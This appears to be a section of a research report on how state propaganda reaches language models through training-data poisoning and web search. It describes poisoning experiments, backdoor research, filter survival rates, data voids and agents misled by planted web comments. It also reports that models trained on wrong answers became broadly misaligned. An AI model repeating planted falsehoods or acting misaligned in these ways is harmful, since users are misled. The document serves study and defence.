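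Finally, the way researchers score a preference can create or hide an effect. Both teams that planted preferences compared the probabilities of two fixed sentences. A model counts as preferring Boeing whether it finds "Boeing is safer" very slightly more probable than "Airbus is safer" or ten times more probable. If a real user asked, the same model might answer that both companies have good safety records, but this method cannot record that answer. *Layer of Truth* also classified the answers that models wrote, and typically 25 to 35 percent matched neither the true nor the false option.

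The two kinds of measurement can give opposite results. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on false answers that contradicted information available to the models. Afterwards the models stated the false answers, but when the researchers compared the probabilities of several options, the true answers were still more probable. A test based on probabilities would therefore have missed the false answers that users would see.

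### Experiments with political text

Some experiments test politics directly instead of using brands as a stand-in. The clearest evidence comes from *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built two collections of text covering the same 52,304 encyclopedia topics, one from Wikipedia and the other from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, which other researchers have found to lean to the right of Wikipedia. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3 models on each collection and had the copies debate political propositions with simulated users over five turns.

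Researchers measured how much more often a model accepted arguments from left-leaning users than from right-leaning ones. The users' politics varied independently of the side they defended. For example, both might oppose a tax, the left-leaning user because it burdened workers and the right-leaning user because it enlarged the state. After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model accepted left-leaning users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted them 1.2 points less often. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap in favor of left-leaning users was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 points after training on Grokipedia.

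These shifts are large and extend to debates that the articles were not written to address. The results are therefore better evidence of a change in general political disposition than any of the experiments on brands or facts. The change can also be hard to classify as damage, because the Grokipedia versions treated the two sides more equally than the Wikipedia versions did.

But fine-tuning a model on a chosen encyclopedia is very different from planting pages on the web. The researchers chose all the text in the last stage of training, and no developer post-trained the models again. Waight and colleagues used a similar approach when they gave Llama 2 further training on Chinese state news. An attacker's pages would be a tiny part of a much larger collection, and the developer would still post-train the model afterwards. The experiment also measured only which users a model agreed with,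 and a model can become more receptive to right-wing users without giving right-wing answers to neutral questions.

Tice and colleagues came closest to testing whether pretraining can give a model a broad disposition, though the one they studied was unrelated to party politics. They tested whether a model that reads about badly behaved AI systems will behave badly. They added invented documents in which AI systems acted either well or badly to the pretraining data of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. These documents made up about 1 percent of the data. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a good and a bad option.

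Without added documents, the base model chose the bad option on 45 percent of questions that resembled the documents and 40 percent of a separate set for which the team had written none. Adding documents about bad AI raised the rate to 51 percent on the matching questions and left it unchanged on the others. After post-training, the model trained on these documents behaved slightly better than the one without added documents. Documents about good AI had a much larger effect, lowering the rate to 9 percent on the matching questions and 6 percent on the others. Much of this improvement persisted through post-training. When a prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on documents about good AI chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model without added documents.

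So planted text can give a model a disposition that extends to new questions and survives post-training. This took about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 13,000 times as many as the 250 documents contained. The documents about good AI worked much better than those about bad AI, perhaps because post-training also pushes models toward good behaviour. If politics works similarly, a campaign would have the best chance of a lasting effect where its message agrees with what the developer already teaches, which is seldom true of propaganda. That is only a guess, and the documents about bad AI did cause an increase in bad behaviour that survived post-training when the team added them by other methods.

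In the same experiment, removing most of the ordinary discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate of bad choices from 45 to 31 percent. That 14-point drop was more than twice the change from adding billions of tokens of purposely negative text to that discussion.

Training a model on one narrow subject can also have unintended effects on its answers about others. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned models on wrong but harmless answers to mathematical questions, the share of misaligned answers on other subjects rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent. The effect was strongest where the training answers conflicted most with the models' existing beliefs. In principle, a model trained on many false war reports could therefore give different answers on subjects the reports never mention. But the fine-tuning was far more concentrated than anything an outsider could do through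 the web. It also produced a general tendency to give harmful answers rather than a political slant, and a developer would be likely to notice that tendency before release.

Training a model on text in a country's language does not necessarily bias it towards that country's official line. Kamińska and Klynina expected a model fine-tuned on Russian text to be more sympathetic to Russian narratives, but Saiga, the Russian-oriented model they tested, rejected a Russian disinformation narrative more strongly than the average of the models in the study. They suggest that its training text may have included journalism and scholarship that disputed such claims, since Russian speakers have argued about them for decades. This is conjecture, because they had not inspected the text, but it illustrates why a dataset's origin is a poor guide to its contents.

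### What remains untested

None of these experiments has planted a broad ideology during pretraining and then looked for it in a model that a commercial developer had post-trained. The 2024 team and Graf and colleagues followed opinions from pretraining into finished models, but those opinions were about printers, rivers and aircraft. Elbouanani and colleagues used political text, but only for fine-tuning. The largest model poisoned from scratch in these studies had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas developers now use trillions. Academic post-training is also much lighter than a commercial developer's, which can include long periods of reinforcement learning and specific work on political even-handedness.

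It isn't clear whether these differences make deployed models more or less vulnerable to planted opinions. More thorough post-training might remove such opinions more completely, as it seemed to do in the larger models of Graf and colleagues. But larger models also learn more from rare text, and a developer cannot train away an opinion that nobody has thought to test for. New research may not settle this soon, because it is moving towards other dangers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for instance, studies whether planted text can create a backdoor that makes an AI agent carry out a harmful action.

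Developers could answer much of the question themselves. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* proposes that developers deliberately put harmless backdoors into their large training runs, in several amounts, and check how many remain at the end. The same method would work for opinions. A developer could plant a preference between two invented political parties in an invented country, train and post-train the model as usual, and then ask it about the parties' policies, including policies the planted text never mentioned.

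## Searches for propaganda in training datasets

Developers rarely publish the text used to train their commercial models, so outsiders cannot check directly how much propaganda it contains. But they can search the public archives that many developers use, and test whether a model has memorised a particular article. DFRLab did both for *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026.

### DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl

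DFRLab searched the archive for material from the Pravda network's English-language site, RT, Doppelgänger and Glassbridge. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other guises. DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model wrote the rest.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model recited |
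|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 in November 2025 | Not testable, since most of the articles are newer than the model's data |
| An RT article about "biolabs" | At least 17 copies from 2023 | The rest of the article, almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's news site | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing |
| Glassbridge's news pages | Pages without article text | Nothing |
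| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Pages with text | One release, almost word for word, and some firms' contact details |

The RT article, from January 2023, promoted a Kremlin falsehood about American and Ukrainian biological laboratories. DFRLab chose the story because it is popular and persistent, and because few non-Russian outlets have covered it. DFRLab thinks the limited coverage elsewhere gives the Russian version more influence over what a model learns. It also thinks the model could reproduce the article because Common Crawl had saved it so often.

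Glassbridge accidentally kept its articles out of Common Crawl's archive. Its sites load them through scripts, which Common Crawl's bot does not run, so the few archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text. The same sites carry paid press releases that load without scripts. One, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, promoted a documentary for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War, timed to coincide with President Biden's Summit for Democracy in March 2023. The model completed the release almost word for word and still gave the film's correct title when DFRLab changed the model's settings.

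From these results DFRLab concluded that training data "has already been compromised".

### What the recited text proves

The RT article is strong evidence that Llama's training data contained that text, because a whole news article is too long and specific for a model to guess. A short passage would be weaker evidence, since a model can sometimes complete one it never saw. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as a numbered list of American presidents, where the pattern makes the next entry predictable. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a direct check for this problem: take 1,000 short passages that a small model has memorised, remove every exact copy from the training data, and see whether the model can complete them when trained without those copies. Outsiders cannot run this check on Llama.

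It is less clear which site the model's training text came from. Other websites republish RT's articles, and the model could have learned this article from any of them. The model may also have learned the CGTN release without being trained on any Glassbridge page, because DFRLab credits its image of the release to PR Newswire, a commercial service that sends press releases to many outlets.

The Doppelgänger result is ambiguous too. DFRLab takes it as a sign that archived pages do not always reach a model, and Meta may have filtered the site out. But Llama may also have trained on the site without being able to reproduce any of it. Models memorise repeated text much more readily, and the nearly 10,000 archived pages could be thousands of different articles saved once or twice each.

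DFRLab also gives no success rate. Testing 100 articles from RT and 100 of similar age from an independent news agency would have shown whether the model had memorised propaganda unusually well. One recited article cannot show that, and a dataset drawn from much of the web would very likely contain some text from RT.

So "compromised" is accurate only in the narrow sense that at least one major model learned from some state propaganda. Neither recited text appears to have been aimed at machines, since RT was writing for readers and CGTN for the press. The test could not reach the network that researchers suspect of writing for language models. DFRLab also did not ask the post-trained version of Llama about biological laboratories, so the audit contains no evidence of a political slant.

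DFRLab states several of these limits itself, but its headline conclusion is stronger than they allow. It warns that archived text may never reach a model, and that nobody can reconstruct a training dataset precisely from a model's completions. It also describes the Llama model as roughly two generations behind the leading systems.

### How small a share of the archive

The 40,000 Pravda pages look very different next to the rest of the archive. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) gives that month's release as 2.29 billion pages, so the share is at most:

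40,000 ÷ 2,290,000,000 ≈ 0.000017, or 0.0017 percent

That is one page in about 57,000. The true share is probably lower, because the 40,000 pages seem to have accumulated over many monthly releases, while the calculation divides them by the number of pages in only one. The archive has captured little of what the network publishes. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* counted more than 3.7 million articles across all languages. The American edition alone would publish 40,000 articles in about three weeks at the rate the American Sunlight Project recorded for it in January 2025.

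Even a tiny share of planted text could affect a model, because such text probably has more effect on subjects that few other pages cover. Counting the pages about each claim separately would be more useful than measuring propaganda's share of the whole dataset. For example, Pravda might supply a negligible share of the pages about the war but most of the pages about an invented scandal in a small Ukrainian town.

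DFRLab nevertheless predicts that this concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on Russian foreign policy. It has not measured any such effect, and models have been trained on far more Russian state media for years. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a public training dataset filtered from Common Crawl. In crawls from mid-2013 to mid-2025, they found 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian state-controlled outlets, about 200 times the number of Pravda pages in DFRLab's count.

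The two figures are not strictly comparable. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so the 8.26 million pages can include the same article several times, but unlike the Pravda pages, they had already passed a filter. State media of every kind, including independent broadcasters such as the BBC, made up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the English pages in each crawl.

### What the dates imply, and what the count misses

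Common Crawl did not archive the English-language Pravda site in quantity until November 2024. A model whose web text came from earlier releases could have seen a few dozen of its pages at most. Llama 3.1 is one such model, since Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the end of 2023 as the cutoff for its data. Training is also an unlikely source for most of the Pravda claims that NewsGuard reported from ten chatbots in March 2025, because developers need months to train and test a model after collecting its data.

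Newer models could have trained on many more of these pages. DFRLab could not check this, because it knew of no sufficiently large and open base model with a late enough training cutoff.

Pravda text could have reached models earlier through several routes that the audit leaves out. The audit's count covers one web domain, but the network also used an older English-language address, and its local portals are much older. Developers' own crawlers may have collected Pravda pages before Common Crawl did, though they may also never have visited the site.

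A wider count, in Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners*, is hard to believe. Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains, and reported nearly 2 million documents from the network in 2024 alone. The search had begun with every web address containing "pravda", which is a common name for newspapers. About a third of the documents were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia each have a well-known news outlet called Pravda that is unrelated to the network. If the final list of domains still included these outlets, that would explain the languages, and also why the count includes 880,000 documents from 2020, three years before the network's western sites opened. Brandizzi classed only about 2.68 percent of the documents as hardcore propaganda, and did not analyse documents in English.

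The same search found about 22,000 documents from these domains in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered dataset from Nvidia. This was 30 per million documents, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi suggests the filters struggle to recognise subtle propaganda. Genuine newspapers on the list would produce the same pattern, because quality filters are meant to keep professional journalism.

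The lack of a reliable count matters most for smaller languages, where the same number of pages makes up a larger share. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual edition and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones, compared with 1.0 percent of the Russian ones. About 60 percent of the state-media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian came from outlets under government control, a broad category that since 2025 has included the American agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. A few publishers can easily supply a large share of the pages in a small language, but we can't tell from these figures which government benefits.

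### How much text survives filtering

A page in Common Crawl still has to get through the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues, who also ran the experiments with planted preferences for companies, estimated the chances for one kind of text: comments that outsiders add to other people's web pages. Their estimate is the product of three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

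The team found comments on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release. It also measured the share of inserted comments that remained after software reduced each page to plain text, which removes menus and other clutter. For this test, the team inserted text into saved copies of pages, not live websites.

The last number is the chance that a page with a surviving comment then passes the filters built for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8 percent of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4 percent of those, and a program that scores quality let through 47.1 percent of the pages that remained, so 5.5 percent passed all three steps. Removing duplicates made no further difference.

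The 0.13 percent is the chance that a randomly chosen page has comments and that a comment planted there reaches the dataset, not the share of training data that is propaganda. For a page where a comment has already been planted, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13 percent of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent. An attacker would reach that level only by placing text on every page with comments. The team concedes that the 3.4 percent may be too high, because a saved page does not show a site's defences against automated posting.

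The share of pages that pass filtering is the figure most likely to differ at a commercial developer. Graf and colleagues tested only one pipeline, chosen because its makers had published it, and they warn that others may give different results. A developer who wanted text in every language would drop the check for English, and that change alone would raise the share from 5.5 to 13.6 percent. A stricter quality score or a longer blocklist would lower it, and outsiders do not know which settings a company uses. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the team's tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted opinions.

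The estimate does not carry over directly to the Pravda network, which publishes on its own sites. As an illustration, applying the 5.5 percent to the 40,000 archived pages would leave about 2,200. But a developer can exclude all of them by blocking the network's domains, whereas comments are scattered over sites that no one would want to block. If the domains are not blocked, articles copied from news agencies might pass a quality filter more often than pages full of comments do.

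Opponents of AI, a different group of attackers, have already gotten planted text into a released dataset. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the tools they use to feed crawlers endless nonsense or text with hidden errors. Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents from three servers running such tools, and the researchers found one page of nonsense in FineWeb. These counts do not give a survival rate, but they show how much a dataset's contents can differ from Common Crawl's.

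In the same study, 66.5 percent of the code samples from one poisoning service contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6 percent of the service's code passed a public filter for programming data, almost the same as the 95.0 percent for real code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such filters check a document's format but not whether its content is correct. A fluent but false war report would probably get through filters for the same reason.

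### Wikipedia and other trusted sources

Propaganda can also enter training data through a site that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a March 2025 investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages contained 922 of the links and Ukrainian-language pages 580, together 79 percent of the total. English-language pages contained 133. Most of the links led to one of the network's oldest sites, a news portal for Crimea.

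Developers often train a model on Wikipedia more than once, which gives it more influence than its size suggests. In DFRLab's figures for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens collected, or 0.6 percent, but made up 3 percent of the training mix. A false sentence that an editor took from a Pravda page and put into Wikipedia could therefore influence a model more than the page itself, and filters that block Pravda's domains would not remove it.

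But a Wikipedia sentence that links to the network is not necessarily false. Many of the articles were biographies, accounts of local politics or chronologies of the war, and Ukrainian editors used many of the links in articles on Russian military losses. The same investigation found 153 user-written notes on X that cited the network's sites, most of them to debunk a claim or point out its Russian origin. DFRLab did not check how many of the Wikipedia sentences were false, or trace any of them into a model. The chatbot answers it collected cited Pravda pages by name, which suggests that the chatbots had found them through web search.

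ISD later found hundreds of other web pages that link to the network. These pages could pass on the network's claims in the same way, and a developer who blocks Pravda's domains would still collect the pages.

Security researchers had warned about trusted sources before anyone connected those sources with Pravda. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two weaknesses. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so if an address expires and someone else buys it, a developer may download something different from what the dataset's makers saw. A periodic snapshot of Wikipedia can also preserve a malicious edit that volunteers later remove. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper's best-known estimate, that spending about $60 on expired addresses could have poisoned 0.01 percent of either of two large image datasets.

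Carlini and colleagues also proposed inexpensive defences against the attacks. They showed that such attacks were feasible, but not that any government had tried one. Expired addresses do not make Common Crawl's archives vulnerable in the same way, because the archives store the pages themselves.

### What developers say they filter out

Developers filter their data, but the categories they describe are seldom political. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists blocked domains, keyword matching and fixed rules among the most widely used methods. Meta's paper on Llama 3 describes removing sites with a lot of personal information, adult sites, and domains ranked harmful under the company's safety standards. That last category could include some propaganda sites, but the filtering evidently did not remove every copy of RT's article about laboratories.

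*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) sorted the filtering methods in developers' technical reports into types. Some developers select documents or sites in advance, some train a program to detect toxic language, and others, including Google for Gemini, refer to a safety policy. A detector of toxic language would catch abuse or hate speech, but it is not designed to flag a calmly written article that contains a false claim about a laboratory.

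Less is public about closed models. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the dataset that Graf and colleagues used, says its makers knew "next to nothing" about the pretraining data of Anthropic's Claude. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that Anthropic combined several data-cleaning methods for Claude 3, and that Qwen's Chinese developer had models score the data and people review it. These accounts are two years old and very general. A company may block the Pravda network without announcing it, and would have good reason to keep its blocklist private.

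In March 2026, *TildeOpen LLM* described a way of filtering training data for Russian state propaganda that its developers believed nobody had used before. They had not tested whether it worked. They had not evaluated the model for political bias, because no standard test exists for the main languages it covers, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. Their strict filtering of Russian text may also have removed forums where Russians discuss their own society.

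Publishers also change the mix by deciding which crawlers to admit. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined the robots.txt files of thousands of news and misinformation sites. Of the reputable news sites with such a file, 60.0 percent asked at least one AI crawler to stay away from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23 percent in September 2023. Between 40 and 50 percent of the reputable sites asked Common Crawl's bot to stay away from the whole site. Part of the gap between reputable and misinformation sites may exist because more popular sites have more staff to manage crawlers. Crawlers can also ignore these requests.

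Li and colleagues found that among English-language state media pages in FineWeb, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The steepest rise began in late 2024, when pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed far less. They attribute this to publishers opting out. State media as a whole had shrunk to 0.19 percent of English pages by then, so the change may matter little for most questions. Still, the proportion of government-controlled news in a model's training data can grow without any government publishing more of it.

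## How web search brings planted pages into answers

A planted page must pass several steps to reach an answer through web search, and it can fail at any of them.

### From a question to a cited answer

A newly planted page can affect an answer only if the chatbot searches the web, and chatbots do not always search. During FDD's study, in October 2025, Claude began to attribute some answers to "general knowledge" or "training data" instead of citing pages. A refusal also keeps a planted page's claims out of the answer, but refusals have become rare. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in NewsGuard's audits of ten chatbots, refusals fell from 31 percent of prompts in August 2024 to zero a year later, after the chatbots had gained web search.

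The chatbot then writes a search query, and its wording largely determines which pages come back. A query containing a planted story's names and details will match the planted page better than it matches general reporting. This can also distort audits, because questions that borrow their wording from Pravda articles make those articles easier to find. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) reworded 100 debunked claims before putting them to chatbots, so that a search would be less likely to return the fact-checks that the claims came from.

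Next a search engine ranks the pages, which keeps out most obscure sites. Earlier studies of conventional search engines, reviewed in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), found that news results come mostly from a few popular outlets and seldom from low-credibility ones. The war in Ukraine seems to be an exception. According to *SWARM* (2026), which introduces a collection of search results labelled for Russian propaganda, audits have found substantial misinformation about the war in search results, especially in Russian.

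Two things can push a propaganda site up the ranking without any effort by its owner. Search engines commonly treat links to a page as a sign of its importance, even when the linking article is critical. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a group that audits algorithms, told NewsGuard that press coverage exposing the Pravda network could therefore be raising its sites in search results, though this is conjecture rather than a measured effect. Propaganda sites also face less competition when reputable newspapers block AI systems from fetching their articles to answer questions. FDD cites a survey by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, in which 71 percent of major news sites did so.

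Different chatbots use different search rankings. Gemini uses Google's index, and Claude uses Brave, a smaller search engine. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in the Ukraine war, Claude cited Pravda, but the first 100 Google results for the same question contained no Pravda page. FDD presents this as a failing of chatbots, but Brave may rank pages differently from Google, or Claude may have searched for something other than the user's exact words.

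The chatbot receives only part of what the search returns. Some systems use just the short extract under each result, about 25 words, while others keep the passages most similar to the question. Selecting passages by similarity removes some planted text, but not reliably, because text planted on a subject is usually relevant to questions about it.

A model can still reject the claims on a planted page when it writes its answer. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, but only four used the citation to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story more credit than it deserves. Pages can also bias an answer without containing anything false. Li and colleagues note that Russian media emphasise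 which country controls a territory, while Ukrainian media emphasise which country it is internationally recognised as belonging to. The mix of Russian and Ukrainian pages that a chatbot retrieves could therefore change how it describes Crimea.

The links in an answer do not always show where a sentence came from. ChatGPT told FDD that more than 50 percent of Gaza was under some form of Israeli control, but the headlines of the two articles it cited gave 70 and 81 percent, for somewhat differently defined areas. A reader who followed the links would have found stronger claims than the answer made.

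### Data voids

After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died there. Before 2025, a search for that name would have found little except an obscure Danish immigrant to nineteenth-century America. Denmark's military denied having any such instructor, but *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that Meta's chatbot and You.com repeated the story as fact. By contrast, when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which newspapers had covered in many languages, all except the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity.

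The propagandists created this data void themselves by inventing a pilot, whom no newspaper could have written about beforehand. Any invented person, document or quotation gives propagandists this advantage until someone publishes a denial that search engines rank highly.

*LLMs grooming or data voids* proposes that search engines warn users about queries with few reliable results, pass those warnings to chatbots, and work with news organisations to fill those gaps in advance. Only the warnings could help with invented stories, because nobody can debunk a story before it exists.

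A void also limits how many people a falsehood can reach. Hardly anyone would ask about Jepp Hansen without having already heard of him. In such cases the chatbot mostly confirms a story people have met elsewhere. This may make them more confident in the story but does little to spread it. A void around a common question, such as a small-town candidate's record, would be more dangerous.

### Planted pages that worked

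A single article on a personal website may be enough to put a false claim into chatbots' answers. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that did not exist. According to his account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the ranking within 24 hours, though some of their answers included a note that it might be a joke. Claude did not repeat it.

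Twenty-four hours is far too short for the page to have affected the answers through training data, despite Schneier's title. The subject was also a data void, a topic on which a search finds little or no other material. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reported that Google's record of searches for it was a flat line.

Germain described two further attempts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. In one, he invented some traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping, and when his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview described two of them as real. In the other, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival hot-dog contest with herself as the winner, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thought this was mainly because a BBC article and several blog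 posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. But an anonymous reader commented under Schneier's post that Grok was already describing the contest as a deliberate fake. Exposing a false story can therefore make it more prominent and also give chatbots the material to correct it.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied the problem more systematically in deep-research agents, which run many searches and turn the results into a long report. The Cornell Tech researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 consumer topics and simulated short additions to pages that the public can edit or comment on. The additions, some of only 13 words, mentioned an invented product or service. When a search returned the altered page, the agents named the invention in 38 to 51 percent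 of their reports. Across all reports, including those whose searches never returned the page, the rate was 22 to 37 percent. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, the inventions included a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin and a dating app for divorced men over 50.

The results varied by topic. When the search results included the altered page, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 percent of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 percent. The researchers suggest that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. If so, models might also repeat a contested political claim less readily than a brunch recommendation, but the researchers tested no political claims. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

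For ethical reasons, the team did not alter live websites, so it could not attack commercial agents. It did count the pages they cited, and user-written pages made up 12.1 percent of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent of those from OpenAI's equivalent. This difference suggests that a developer's choices can greatly reduce exposure to planted pages.

### How often chatbots cite state-aligned media

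These demonstrations show that planted pages can reach answers, but they don't measure how often propaganda does. Several studies have counted citations to estimate this. Their headline figures differ mainly because they asked different questions and counted different sources.

| Study | Chatbots and questions | Sources counted | Answers citing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDD, October–November 2025 | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini; about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | State-aligned media of many countries | 57% |
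| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek; 15 questions on Ukraine in five languages | Russian state media and covert Russian outlets | 18% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids*, April 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok; 13 prompts on Kremlin claims | Pravda network only | 8% |

FDD's figure depends heavily on Al Jazeera, which the chatbots cited 52 percent of the time. A reader who does not count Al Jazeera as propaganda would get a much lower total. The figures for Russia alone are more relevant here. Pravda and TASS, a Russian state news agency, appeared in citations for 20 percent of the neutral questions on Ukraine, or about four of only 20 questions.

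In his study for ISD, Maristany de las Casas found that the share of answers citing Russian sources rose from 11 percent for neutral questions to 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. He attributes the rise to the chatbots' tendency to confirm what a question assumes. But the questions also differed in subject. The neutral question on refugees asked how European states support them, while the most hostile one asked for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Few reliable outlets will have published anything that answers the second question, so even a chatbot without that tendency might find mostly propaganda. Only two links in the study led to Pravda sites.

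The language of the question made little difference in that study, but all five languages were western European. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that 16.7 percent of citations to a country's own outlets went to state-controlled media when the question was in the national language, compared with 6.0 percent when it was in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English.

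The same paper reports that AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. This gap seems to come from commercial outlets losing citations rather than from a preference for state media. State-controlled outlets received 1.01 times their share of traffic in citations, while commercial outlets received only 0.61 times theirs. That could happen without anyone planting pages if many commercial outlets charge for access or block AI systems.

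For NewsGuard's audit of May 2026, Marchl and colleagues tested the free version of Claude on ten recent pro-Kremlin falsehoods, using two prompts for each, written in the style of ordinary users. In three of the 20 answers (15 percent), Claude repeated the falsehood and cited Russian state-affiliated media. In seven earlier audits, from March 2025 to February 2026, it had cited such sources in only 4 percent of its answers to similar prompts. Across the new audit, including prompts that imitated propagandists, Claude cited RT and three Pravda sites. In the earlier audits, it had cited Pravda sites in support of falsehoods only twice and had never cited RT that way.

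The increase may be real, but it rests on only three answers. If Claude's true rate had stayed at 4 percent, a test of 20 independent prompts would still produce three or more such citations about one time in 23. The actual probability is higher, because each falsehood supplied two prompts and so the prompts were not fully independent. Repeating the test with a hundred falsehoods would settle whether the rate rose. Even a confirmed increase would most likely reflect a change in Claude's search or in how carefully it checks sources, not a political change in the model.

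### Telling search from weights

The most direct way to test whether a false claim came from search is to ask the same model the same question with search off. If the claim disappears, search supplied it. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training or made it up.

None of the citation studies above made this comparison. FDD came closest when it repeated its questions through developer interfaces instead of the chatbots' apps, and Pravda citations fell to about a fifth of their previous rate. But FDD did not establish that search was off, and it suggested several possible causes for the drop, including slightly different models and tools. NewsGuard's audits from before and after the chatbots gained search do not isolate the effect of search either, because the models and the false claims also changed that year.

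Dates are good evidence of whether a model got a claim from training or from search, and using them requires no special access. A model cannot have learned in training about events after its training data ended. NewsGuard's test of Claude in late April 2026 used falsehoods that had circulated since January, so the details very probably came from search. Training could still have contributed indirectly, since a model trained on many false stories about Ukrainian corruption might more readily accept a new one. A claim from before the cutoff could have come from either training or search.

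Checking whether the cited page contains the false detail also helps show whether the claim came from that page. In the NewsGuard audit, Claude stated that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the Tisza river to avoid conscription, and it cited RT and a Pravda site. The 2024 RT article gave a total of 45 deaths, which was accurate at the time, so it cannot have supplied the monthly figure. The Pravda page probably did, because the Pravda network had spread the claim. A match on a common talking point would be weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the point in training and then found a page to cite.

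Blocking a website can also help show whether a false answer came from search or from the model's training. If the answer disappears at once and the model has not changed, it must have come from search. If the answer stays the same, it could have come from either, because search may have found another copy. Outsiders can seldom use this test, since companies rarely announce what they block or when.

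By these standards, the hot-dog ranking came from search, and Claude's answer about the Tisza most likely did too. Neither is evidence about whether the weights are slanted. Search can hide a slant if good pages correct what the model would have answered from memory, so a chatbot that does well in an audit with search on could still have learned propaganda in training.

### The limits of blocking

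Blocking addresses may not be enough to keep planted text out of answers. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and then used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, as sources. If Microsoft had blocked the sites, the same text still reached answers through VK. The change was incomplete, though. *LLMs grooming or data voids* reports that almost all the Pravda citations in its test on 22 April 2025 came from Copilot.

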